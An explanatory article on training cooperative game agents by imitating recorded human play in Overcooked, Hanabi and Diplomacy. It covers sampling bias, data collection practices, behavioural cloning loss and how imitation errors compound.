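# Training agents to cooperate by imitating human play, and what happens when the players are not representative

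## What learning cooperation from human play means

Learning cooperation from human play is a family of machine learning methods for building agents that work with people or stand in for them. Researchers record people playing a game in which cooperation matters, then train a model to reproduce what those people did. The games are small, such as one in which two cooks share a kitchen or one in which four players draw on a common fund. Researchers use small games partly because a computer can log every situation and action for the model to learn from.

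In research on cooperation, "play data" means recorded games, with rules, other players and usually a score. Robotics researchers use the phrase for recordings of a person steering a robot to handle objects with no set task. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019) describes an operator who picks goals out of curiosity, such as getting a ball into a cup by placing, tossing or bouncing it, and stresses that this behaviour is deliberate, not random. *DreamFormer* (2026), on robotic manipulation, uses the phrase the same way.

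### The basic terms

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a cook who holds an onion beside a half-full pot, a policy might give a 90% probability to dropping the onion in and divide the rest between walking away and standing still. For a policy $\pi$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi(a \mid s)$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) lets the policy depend on the history of the game as well, because a player learns what a partner is like from what the partner has already done.

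Behavioural cloning means training a policy by supervised learning to predict the action a recorded person took in each situation. The resulting model is called a clone, though some papers write "virtual player" or "human model". If nine times out of ten the recorded players dropped the onion in, the clone should do so about as often. If they often stood still, it should also stand still about as often. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same recordings but estimates the reward function under which the behaviour would make sense.

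Self-play needs no recordings. The agent trains by playing with copies of itself, as when a chess program plays both White and Black and adjusts its policy after each game.

In a coordination game, the players share a goal and must fit their actions together, like two people carrying a sofa through a doorway. In a social dilemma, each player gains by being selfish, but all do better if all cooperate. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma in which four players receive shares of a common pool, and each decides how much to keep as income and how much to return. Every unit returned adds 1.4 units to the pool. A player earns the most in the current round by keeping everything, but if everyone does this, the pool runs out and the game ends.

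A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works because others follow it too. Driving on the right is the stock example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts conventions with eating and sleeping, which everybody does but for which a society has no equally good alternative. Game theorists make the idea precise using an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) treats a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game.

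A norm is a shared expectation in a group about what one ought to do, often backed by approval or punishment. For example, fishers may limit their catch because their neighbours would condemn them otherwise. The line between norms and conventions is not sharp, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions the rule about which side of the road to drive on in its account of norms. For anyone copying behaviour, the important difference is whether a person can gain by breaking the rule alone. Once everyone else drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left, but a fisher who exceeds the catch limit does gain unless somebody punishes it. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, tie social norms to games like the fishers', where breaking the rule can benefit the individual, and describe these norms as solutions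 specific to a group and a context.

### The kitchen game

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that most later work adapts. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a bowl and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step, a cook has six options: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them (for example, to pick up an onion, put it down or fill a bowl). Onions and bowls never run out, so the scarce resource is time. Carroll and colleagues scored games over 400 steps.

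The difficulty comes from the kitchens' floor plans. Of the five that Carroll and colleagues use, one is so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other. Another is a ring, where the cooks can move easily if both go the same way round. In a third, each cook can reach only some of what is needed, so neither can deliver a soup alone. In a fourth, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them round it, which is not obvious to a newcomer. In the fifth, each cook is better placed to do a different job, and Carroll and colleagues use this kitchen to show how coordination goes wrong. In their example, one soup is ready, a second pot still needs an onion, and the person is standing near the bowls. The quickest plan is for the person to go back for the onion while the agent serves the soup, but the person will probably pick up a bowl. If the agent assumes the person will make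 the best move, both cooks go for a bowl and the second pot stays unfilled.

Later versions of Overcooked change the rules, sometimes enough to make it a different kind of game. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) put the cooks in separate halves of the kitchen, gave them separate scores (10 points a soup) and ended each round after 60 seconds. One cook has to walk much farther to get onions. The other can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the halves, but this takes time away from making their own soups. Because the scores are separate, handing over an onion is a gift rather than the teamwork it would be under a shared score. Readers of a paper that uses Overcooked therefore need to know how it assigns points.

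### Why cooperation needs human data

Agents can play chess and Go at superhuman level without ever having seen a human game. Training agents for a cooperative kitchen game might still require recordings of people, because a mismatch between the players affects the payoff differently than in chess or Go.

Consider a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Write $u(\pi, \sigma)$ for the first player's expected payoff when that player uses $\pi$ and the opponent uses $\sigma$. An equilibrium strategy $\pi^*$ secures the value

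$$v = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma),$$

and it follows that $u(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge v$ for every $\sigma$ whatsoever. The opponent can be a grandmaster, a beginner or somebody with a very odd style; the floor holds against all of them. In a balanced game, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out, this means not losing on average, whoever the opponent is. Nobody has to know anything about people to get that guarantee.

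(The guarantee belongs to the equilibrium, and training has to get there first. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but can go round in circles in games with hidden information such as poker. More careful versions of self-play handle those too: Bakhtin and colleagues state that, given enough computing power and memory, self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game.)

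In a simple driving game, two drivers score 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria. An agent trained by self-play will settle on one side and score 1 with a copy of itself, but it will score 0 in a town that drives on the other side. The designer could not have predicted this from the agent's training record. If there are $k$ equally good conventions and the designer doesn't know which one the town follows, the agent has a $1/k$ chance of learning the right one. Picking a convention at random every time guarantees an average score of $1/k$ in any town, but this is well below the 1 that the agent would score by following the town's convention.

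In a simulated traffic game with ten agents, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that separate training runs led to two incompatible conventions about which side of the road to keep to. Agents scored well with their training partners and worse with agents from an incompatible run. Language is the extreme case of this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues remark that an agent trained from scratch by self-play in a game with free communication would almost certainly not arrive at English. The problem also occurs with simpler signals. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

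The clearest comparison comes from the board game Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory but need one another's support to win it. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier agent named DORA reached superhuman strength without human data in a two-player zero-sum version of the game. In the full seven-player game, DORA did well with copies of itself but badly with anyone else. Since the board game and the general approach were the same, the difference is probably due to the need to fit in with others, though going from two players to seven changes other things as well.

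Besides learning people's conventions, an agent has to cope with their mistakes. Carroll and colleagues show why with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a branch where it can count on 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative game, the agent heads for the branch where good play by both would bring 8, but the person errs and both get 1, the worst outcome available. An agent can therefore use recordings of human play to learn which of many workable conventions people use and how far they stray from it. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that the future partners had already settled into an equilibrium, so their agent only needed to learn the convention. Carroll and colleagues dropped that assumption, and their agents that trained with a clone scored higher overall beside real people than agents that trained only with other agents.

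Theory also does not determine how much someone will give up for the group in a social dilemma, because that depends on the person. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Deep mechanism design* that people rely on rules of thumb and weigh losses more heavily than gains, so simulated players who simply maximise their payoff can behave quite differently from real ones.

Human data may not be indispensable for training cooperative agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. Many of these papers try to do without recordings by training an agent with a wide variety of artificial partners. Zhang and Liang's team trained their own agent this way across many computer-generated kitchens, and in games with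 73 people it scored higher than five rival agents. But none of the rivals had trained with a clone, so the experiment leaves open how much human recordings would have added. Variety can probably replace some of what recordings provide in a small kitchen, but it is much harder to see how variety alone would lead an agent to learn English.

### Four uses of a clone

The simplest way to use a model trained to imitate human play is to make it the agent. A person then plays with a partner that reproduces the habits and errors of earlier players. Carroll and colleagues point out that an imitation model typically cannot do better than the people it imitates.

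More often the clone serves as a training partner. The designer puts the clone into the game as part of the environment, and a second agent learns by trial and error to score well with it. Knott and colleagues say that if the clone's policy is close enough to the real person's, the agent will play well with the real person too. Where the clone is wrong, the agent may learn to depend on behaviour that no person shows.

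A clone can also serve as a test partner, which researchers call a human proxy. It is inexpensive, always available, and plays the same way for every agent under test. Zhang and colleagues used a proxy alongside their 73 participants. An error in a proxy makes the agent's score misleading but doesn't make the agent worse. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two and trained a clone on each half, one for practice and one for testing, so that they didn't test an agent with the same model it had trained with.

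Finally, researchers can build a simulated group of clones and try out rules on it. Koster and colleagues filled their common-pool game with clones and used it to train a "social planner", an agent that decides how much each player receives, before any real group played under it. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that collecting human data is too slow and costly to involve people throughout training. Errors can build up in a simulated group, since what one clone returns to the pool affects what the others receive in the next round.

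### Whose play

Whatever was particular about the people recorded carries over into all four uses. The sample is the people whose games the researchers recorded, and the target population is the people the trained agent is meant to work with or represent. If a company records 200 students and sells a kitchen robot to care homes, the students are the sample and the residents and staff are the target population.

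Self-selection occurs when people who choose to take part in a study differ from those who do not. An advertisement for a paid online cooking game reaches people who have an account on a crowd-work site and an hour to spare, and those who dislike timed games can ignore it. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that most experimental participants come from. The two problems can occur separately. A perfectly random sample of Dutch adults would still be WEIRD despite having no self-selection, and a study of volunteers in rural Peru could be self-selected without being WEIRD.

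Who the players are matters only if people play differently, and at least sometimes they do. Oliveira and colleagues recruited 190 US adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. In the first round, the Latino participants left an average of 0.24 onions on the bridge per soup they delivered, and the White participants left 0.14. The spread within each group was larger than the gap between them (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21), so group membership is a poor guide to how any one person plays. A clone trained on the pooled games would still give more weight to the larger group, and its average behavior would match neither group's.

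It therefore matters whose play an agent learned from and who will use it. Tacchetti and colleagues raise the same issue about rules designed by an AI system, noting that researchers must decide which groups to sample and that a majority vote among users of a crowdsourcing site can shut out legitimate minority views. Carroll and colleagues trained two clones, one for practice and one for testing, on games played by a single pool of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. There were between 12 and 17 recorded games per kitchen. An agent can score well with both clones and still be a poor partner for people who would never have signed up for the site.

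## Recruiting players and recording their games

Carroll and colleagues trained their Overcooked clones on 76 games, while researchers who work on Hanabi and Diplomacy have used archives of well over 100,000. The collections also differ in where researchers looked for players, whom they paired them with, what they told and paid them, and which games they threw away. These decisions are hard to correct later, because a team can't go back and ask a crowdworker from 2019 how old she was or whether she thought her partner was a bot.

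### Where the players come from

Researchers can recruit strangers quickly through a crowdwork site and still control the rules, the instructions and the length of each game. Carroll and colleagues put their kitchen game on a web page and recorded pairs of Mechanical Turk workers for about 1,200 time steps per game. They do not report these players' pay, age or gender. Of the 60 workers who later tried out the finished agents, 38 were male, 19 were female and 3 were other, and they were aged 20 to 59.

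Hobby sites offer far more games but give researchers far less control. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to build five stacks of cards, for a top score of 25. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained human proxies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the site hanab.live, and released 3,079 of the games to other researchers. All the games follow the "H-group conventions", techniques that the site's community publishes and teaches. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the games still vary plenty, because players combine the techniques differently depending on their skill. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, caution that measurements on this community describe taught play, not typical human play.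 Both points seem right, since the archive holds many styles but people who learned Hanabi from its printed rules may not play in any of them.

Diplomacy has the largest archives. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, assembled 156,468 anonymised games. Players could write to each other privately in 105,266 of them, but the dataset omits the messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, later obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, including 40,408 with dialogue and nearly 13 million messages, and used them to train Cicero, an agent that negotiates in English. Apart from some fast games, players on this site usually have 24 hours for each turn. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) gives the usual length of a game as one to two months. So most players in the archive were people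 willing to give a board game daily attention for weeks.

Researchers can also recruit hobbyists for a particular study. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) looked for Hanabi players on Reddit, the BoardGameArena forum, Twitter, Facebook and two Discord channels, and still had trouble finding enough people "with good intent". *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) wrote directly to top players of a two-player version of Diplomacy, explaining that the bot might be superhuman and asking for ten games. Five people played, and the site ranked them 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th. A sample this strong is useful for testing whether a bot can beat the best players, but not for learning how people usually play.

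Hiring contractors for several weeks makes sense when a game takes too long to learn in a crowdwork session, because contractors turn up on time and can be trained. However, researchers may judge the data by hours played instead of the number of players, and a thousand games by ten contractors still show the habits of only ten people.

| Dataset | Where players came from | People or games | Pay | Demographic record |
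|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues: games for training clones | Mechanical Turk | 76 games in five kitchens, after exclusions | Not reported | Not reported |
| Carroll and colleagues: games with finished agents | Mechanical Turk | 60 people | Not reported | Gender, age range |
| Dizdarević and colleagues: Hanabi | hanab.live | 147,621 games, of which 3,079 released | Hobby play | None; released games lack player identifiers |
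| Paquette and colleagues: Diplomacy moves | Online Diplomacy | 156,468 games | Hobby play | None; anonymised |
| Bakhtin and colleagues: Diplomacy moves and messages | webDiplomacy.net | 125,261 games, of which 40,408 with dialogue | Hobby play | Skill rating only; accounts de-identified |

Most of these studies record little about players' demographics. Oliveira and colleagues are an exception: they recruited 300 US adults by self-described group because they set out to compare groups. In the archives, the closest thing to demographic data is often a detail that a player happened to mention. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, searched the messages for pronouns and found that 75% were masculine and 1% feminine. These figures show how players referred to others, not the players' own genders, but Cicero learned this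 pattern and overused masculine pronouns with its own partners.

Skill is easier to reconstruct than age or gender. Brown and colleagues computed a rating for each de-identified account and sorted the ratings into five bands. During play, they set Cicero's dialogue model to the top band so it would write like the better players.

Even anonymous player identifiers are very useful, because they let researchers account for the same people playing many games. Fukushima and Puphal measured how much more often a played card succeeds than would be expected from the literal content of the hints. In 425 games by 155 people on hanab.live, the advantage was 26.16 percentage points. Treating every game as independent gives an uncertainty interval of 25.31 to 26.99. But the same pairs kept playing together, and grouping the games by pair (there were 95) widens the interval to 24.05 to 28.28, about two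 and a half times as wide. Fukushima and Puphal could not make the same correction for the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, because those have no player identifiers.

### A person or a disguised bot as the partner

Carroll and colleagues trained their clones on recordings of people playing with people, and paired people with artificial partners only to test the finished agents. This makes sense if the clone should behave as people do with each other. However, two people have to be online at once, and each participant gets a different partner. A bot is always available and plays the same way with everyone, but the recordings then show how people respond to that bot. This may be more useful to know for an agent that will itself play with people.

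What participants believe about their partner also matters. Carroll and colleagues told the 60 test players that their partner was an AI system. In many games, the person hardly tried to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these players wanted to find out where the agent would break. They removed 41 of at most 300 games, some for this behavior and others because the recordings were broken. In the cleaned data, the agent trained with a clone did significantly better than the self-play agent ($p = .01$), but with all the data included, the difference fell just short of significance ($p = .06$).

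WebDiplomacy informs its users that it takes part in AI research, but Brown and colleagues did not tell the players in Cicero's games that one of their opponents was a bot. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass for a person, and they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In earlier experiments without dialogue, several players had said they tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. After the Cicero experiment, the team told all the participants about the bot and asked for consent before publishing anyone's conversations.

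To hide which players were artificial, the Hanabi study that recruited through forums and advertisements gave every player a random username. The agents also paused before each move, and paused longer when their preferences were spread over several moves, because an instant move in a hard position would have given them away.

Telling players that their partner is a bot encourages them to test or attack it, while concealing this postpones informed consent until after the game. Researchers who conceal it can at least ask each player at the end whether they suspected a bot, and store the answer with the game record.

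### Pay, scoring and the shape of a session

Crowdworkers paid a flat fee to play a cooking game earn the same whether or not they cook. A bonus per soup encourages effort, and as long as both cooks share the score, it gives them the same goal. In a social dilemma such as a common-pool game, players whose points are worth nothing outside the game can be generous without losing money. An agent trained to imitate them may therefore be more generous than the same people would be with their own income at stake. A bonus tied to individual points makes giving cost money, which is usually what the researcher wants to study, and the size of the bonus determines how much it costs.

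Hobby archives have no wages, but they do have scoring rules, and these can change how much a weak ally has to gain from loyalty. Diplomacy has 34 supply centres, the territories that players fight over. Suppose three survivors agree to a draw while holding 17, 12 and 5 of them. Paquette and colleagues describe two common ways to score this. Equal shares give the weakest player 33% of the points; shares in proportion to centres give the same player 15%. Cicero's games used a third rule, in which a player with $c_i$ centres receives

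$$\frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2},$$

and the weakest player's share falls to about 5%. Under the first rule, a player with five centres should be content to sit tight until the draw. Under the third, the same player has a strong reason to turn on a neighbour. A clone trained on a mixture of these games without a label for the scoring rule will learn an average loyalty that may suit none of them. The Cicero team did include the scoring system among the inputs to its dialogue model, along with the length of the turns and whether the game was anonymous.

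A tutorial can teach players the behaviour that the researcher hopes to observe. In one Overcooked kitchen, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it. If the tutorial demonstrated this, nearly every recorded pair would look well coordinated, and the researcher could not tell from the games how many pairs would have discovered it on their own.

Practice effects are hard to avoid because people learn as they play. Carroll and colleagues had everyone play the five kitchens in the same order, so the recordings from the last kitchen come from people who had already played the other four. Shuffling the order for each player would spread that experience evenly across the kitchens. In the two-player Diplomacy study, the invited experts could play the bot as often as they liked before the ten matches that counted, so they could learn how it played.

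The length of a game can also affect how people play. Someone who knows that the game ends at step 400 can avoid starting a soup that won't be ready in time. Carroll and colleagues compared 400-step games between people and agents with the first 400 steps of much longer games between people, who had no reason to hurry yet. They expect the difference in length had little effect.

Anonymity keeps old friendships and grudges from affecting a study, but it can also remove the conditions in which people normally cooperate. Many advanced Hanabi players mostly play with people they know and refine their strategies together after each game. The 2022 Hanabi study had experts with more than 500 hours of experience play with a range of anonymous strangers, and both artificial agents in the study outscored them. The experts were playing without the partners with whom they had worked out their conventions,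 so a clone trained on these games would copy how they cope with strangers.

### Games that somebody left

The more players a game needs, the more likely it is that someone will leave before the end. If each player independently has a 5% chance of leaving, a two-player game is completed about 90% of the time ($0.95^2$), and a seven-player game only about 70% of the time ($0.95^7$). Researchers usually discard the unfinished games, which removes impatient people and people with bad connections, along with the moves of everyone playing with them. Some people also leave because their partner is selfish or plays badly, and a dataset of completed games omits this behaviour even though it is relevant to cooperation.

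Many cleaning rules also remove bad play. Carroll and colleagues dropped games that were too short and games that scored below roughly what one person could have managed alone. That threshold was 220 points in the cramped kitchen and 280 in the one where each cook is better placed for a different job. (It was 160 in the kitchen where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, so it must have had some other basis there.) Such a rule removes people who weren't trying, but it also removes pairs who were trying and kept getting in each other's way. Those pairs most need a helpful partner, and an agent that trains with a clone of the remaining players will rarely meet anyone like them.

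The Hanabi archive seems to have a similar gap. A team that makes three mistakes loses all its lives and scores zero, but the lowest scores that Dizdarević and colleagues list are 1 for two players and 2 for three, so the archive apparently contains no such games. Not all unfinished games were removed, because at least one two-player game lasted only two moves, which is too short to end under the rules. The publicly released games are even more selected, with no score below 13 and a two-player average of 23.37. Fukushima and Puphal's sample from the same site covers all skill levels and averages 18.52.

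This selection changes how often some conventions appear in the data. Hanabi players sometimes hint at one card to make their partner play a different one. Plays that follow such indirect hints make up about 4% of the plays in Fukushima and Puphal's sample, but about 2% in the released games. The overall pattern of conventions is nearly the same in both, so a model trained on the released games would learn most of the community's habits correctly but underestimate how often players use a few of the unusual ones.

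In Diplomacy, keeping only strong players would also change the kinds of messages in the data, because successful players tend to negotiate differently. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from webDiplomacy for eight tactics, including apologies, compliments and building rapport. Players who used more of any of these tactics tended to gain more territory that game year (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24), and eventual winners used more of them than losers did. The correlations are modest and don't prove that the tactics win games.

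In Diplomacy, a unit holds its position by default if its player submits no order. Unless the log marks the missed deadline, an absent player looks like one who chose to defend, and the clone learns to defend slightly too often. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) filled in a missing move when the rules allowed only one. It excluded games that still could not be replayed after such corrections, as well as games with fewer than seven players.

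When a player leaves, replacing them with a bot lets the others finish the session, but they are then responding to a machine. If nobody records when the switch happened, the clone will learn these responses as part of how people treat each other. It is safer to mark the switch and keep the data from before and after it separate.

### AI players among the participants

Participants who don't want to play can have software play for them. In a two-player game, this spoils both players' data, because the honest partner is adapting to a program.

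Game archives already contain bots, including some that researchers put there. The agent in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* spent three months playing on webDiplomacy, partly in anonymous games, and Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous league in 2022. Anyone who downloads games from those periods to study human play has to find and remove these bots. Fukushima and Puphal applied two levels of bot exclusion to their hanab.live sample before treating it as human play.

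A live game is harder to hand over to a general-purpose chatbot than a questionnaire, because the software has to follow the board and fit in with a partner. Dizdarević and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 written descriptions of Hanabi positions and had it play with their human proxies. In two-player games it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt also explained the H-group conventions, with a median of zero both times. The two-player games in the archive average about 23, and even Fukushima and Puphal's sample, with its weaker players, averages about 18.5. A player relying on that model would have stood out at once. But DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, the test covered only 100 games, and the model did much better with three players (a median of 18). Purpose-built software is a bigger worry, because an agent trained without any human games averaged 21.04 with the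 same proxies, which is close enough to human scores to escape notice.

Partners may not notice a bot either. In the earlier Diplomacy experiments without dialogue, players who tried to identify the bot often couldn't. Dialogue gives people more clues. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), 69 people played 24 games in which Cicero filled the remaining seats, and then guessed which players were bots. First-time players had an average F-score of 0.77, and returning players did better. The F-score combines the share of bots a player found with the share of their accusations that were right, and 1 is perfect. The 0.77 is less impressive than it sounds, because in a game with three people, four of a player's six opponents are Cicero, and accusing all six would earn 0.8 if the score counts Cicero as the target.

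Live multiplayer games therefore probably prevent the laziest kind of cheating, at least for now, but offer little protection against a participant with a competent bot. These experiments measure what bots can do and whether people spot them, but not how many crowdworkers use them. A researcher who recruits on a crowdwork site would need that number to know how much of the data to distrust.

### What a dataset should record

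- A stable pseudonym for each player, so that others can count people and spot pairs who play together repeatedly.
- Where and when recruitment took place, the wording of the invitation, and how many people started and finished.
- Age, gender, country, language and experience with the game, collected with consent, or a plain note that nobody asked.
- The scoring rule, the base pay and the formula for any bonus.
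- The full instructions and tutorial, the practice games, and the order in which each person played the levels.
- Who or what controlled each seat at every moment, what the players knew about it, and what they suspected.
- The time of every move, with missed turns, disconnections and departures marked as such.
- The raw games beside the cleaned ones, with each exclusion rule, the number of games it removed, and the checks for bots.

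## Training a model to copy players' actions

Behavioural cloning trains a model on labelled examples, each pairing a recorded situation with the action the player chose, much as a spam filter learns from emails that people have sorted. The procedure has few steps, and most of its difficulties appear only when the trained model starts to play.

### From recordings to a policy

Carroll and colleagues split each two-player recording into two single-player ones, so that each game provided training data from both cooks' positions. This gave about 36,000 steps per kitchen, which they divided between the practice clone and the test clone. They encoded each situation as 64 numbers, including where the partner, the nearest onion and the pots were relative to the player, and which way the player was facing. The encoding left out the time remaining and anything the partner had done earlier, so the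 clone could not reproduce any choices that depended on them.

The 64 numbers go into a small network with two hidden layers, which outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average penalty over all $N$ recorded steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $s_i$ for the encoded situation and $a_i$ for what the person did. The loss for a step is 0.11 if the clone gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave only 0.01. A clone that gives six actions equal probability has a loss of 1.79 at every step.

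Minimising this loss makes a clone match the players' frequencies. If people drop the onion in nine times out of ten and otherwise stand still, a clone that drops it with probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. The loss there is still 0.33, because nobody could predict these players perfectly.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, derives the same loss from the probability of a whole game. That probability is a product in which the player's choices alternate with the game's responses, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

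$$\ln P_\theta(\text{game}) = \sum_t \ln p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The first sum describes how the game works and doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training doesn't require it. A clone can therefore learn to cook without a model of the kitchen and without playing the game. But it gets no practice dealing with the results of its own actions.

### Choosing an action during play

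During play, the program has to turn the six probabilities into one action at every step. Sampling from them keeps each action about as frequent as it was among the players. Always taking the most likely action removes rare blunders, but it can make the clone freeze.

In the Overcooked recordings used in *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022), people waited in roughly 40% to 65% of steps, probably because the game's clock runs faster than people can act. If a clone gives "wait" a probability of 55% in some situation and always takes the most likely action, it waits. Unless the partner changes something, the situation stays the same, so a clone without memory keeps waiting until the game ends. A clone that samples its actions from the same probabilities would wait ten times in a row only about once in 400 tries.

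In a side experiment with planning agents, Carroll and colleagues made every player deterministic to keep the computation manageable. The players often got into loops that lasted for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Sampling actions didn't fully solve the problem. Clones still sometimes kept walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that a clone takes a random action after three or more steps in the same place. They noticed no significant side effects. But if people wait 55% of the time, three waits in a row happen by chance about one time in six, so the rule will also interrupt some ordinary waiting. Anyone who uses it should compare how long the clone and the recorded players stand still.

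### When players differ from one another

Suppose a game has four rounds, and in each round one player asks the other for an onion. Half the recorded players always share and half never do. A clone that sees only the current request finds sharing in half the examples, so the loss is lowest when it shares with probability 0.5. This is the right frequency for the group, but it describes none of its members. The clone gives the same answer all four times with probability

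$$2 \times (0.5)^4 = \frac{1}{8},$$

whereas every real player does so every time. In the other seven cases out of eight, the clone plays like a person who doesn't exist. An agent that trains with this clone would learn that a partner's past generosity is no guide to what the partner will do next, which is wrong for everybody in the recordings.

More data would not help, because 0.5 is already the correct probability given the network's input. Adding the history of the game to that input does help. The clone's response to the first request is still a coin flip, but its input then includes that first choice. Since every recorded player who shared once went on sharing, the clone learns to do so too. Recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, can learn this from the recordings. Carroll and colleagues suggest them because people also adapt to their partner as they play, which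 a clone without memory cannot do.

Another way is to assume that each player has a hidden type $z$ that stays fixed throughout the game. The clone's policy is then an average over types, weighted by how probable each type is given the history $h_t$:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_z P(z \mid h_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z).$$

The same formula works when the types are less extreme. If generous players share 90% of the time and stingy ones 10%, a new player shares with probability 0.5. That probability rises to 0.82 after the player has shared once and 0.89 after they have shared twice. To simulate a player, the program draws a type at the start and keeps it, so half the simulated players are generous and half are stingy. If the dataset has stable pseudonyms, researchers can fit one clone per person, as Carroll and colleagues propose. They can also use a generative model of partners to infer the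 types.

A model that takes the history of play into account needs much more data than one that uses only the current situation, because there are many more histories than situations. When two players choose between two actions each, there are 256 possible histories after four rounds and more than a million after ten. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) works out the consequences for an agent joining a group of cooperating people. If the group's members may react in any way to an unfamiliar move, for example by refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game, the agent has to imitate a member perfectly from start to finish. The data needed for this grows exponentially with the length of the game.

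Çelikok and colleagues get around this by assuming that, whoever the partner is, no single fixed action would have earned a group member much more on average than the member's actual play. The agent then only has to imitate people during an opening phase, until it has learned what its partner prefers. After that, it commits to a strategy under which the partner's best reply earns the partner nearly as much as cooperation within the group does. The amount of data needed still grows exponentially, but with the length of the opening phase instead of the whole game.

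The theorem assumes a lookup table that acts at random in any history missing from the data. A neural network treats similar histories alike, so it should need fewer games, though the theorem can't be used to calculate how many fewer. The theorem also assumes that the dataset lists every player's type, which the Hanabi and Diplomacy archives do not.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that at each step, a clone has a 1% chance of doing something no recorded player would have done. Its chance of finishing a 400-step kitchen game without any such deviation is $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%. To finish half its games without one, its chance of deviating at each step would have to be below 0.17%.

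One odd move is often harmless, but it can put the clone in a situation that never occurs in the recordings, such as standing in a corner with a bowl while both pots are empty. The clone then has no example to copy, so its next action is unreliable and can lead to a situation even less like the recordings. The partner also reacts. A person may step aside and let the clone recover, or may give up on it and start cooking alone, and recordings of two competent people contain few examples of either.

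Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the standard bound on the damage. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the clone's average error rate in the situations that the recorded players reach. Suppose that a step can cost at most 1 point. If the first error happens at step $t$, it can at worst spoil that step and all the later ones, which costs $T - t + 1$ points. In the worst case all the errors fall at the very start of the game. The first step then goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon T$ and the mistake costs $T$ points, so the expected loss compared with the recorded players is at most

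$$\varepsilon T^2.$$

The bound on the loss is proportional to the error rate $\varepsilon$ and to the square of the game's length $T$. If each error added to the loss only on the step where it happened, the bound would be $\varepsilon T$.

For the kitchen clone, $\varepsilon T$ is 4 points, while $\varepsilon T^2$ is 1,600. A 400-step game has only 400 points to lose, so the quadratic bound does not rule out total failure. The bound would guarantee a loss of no more than 4 points only if the error rate were at most 1 in 40,000.

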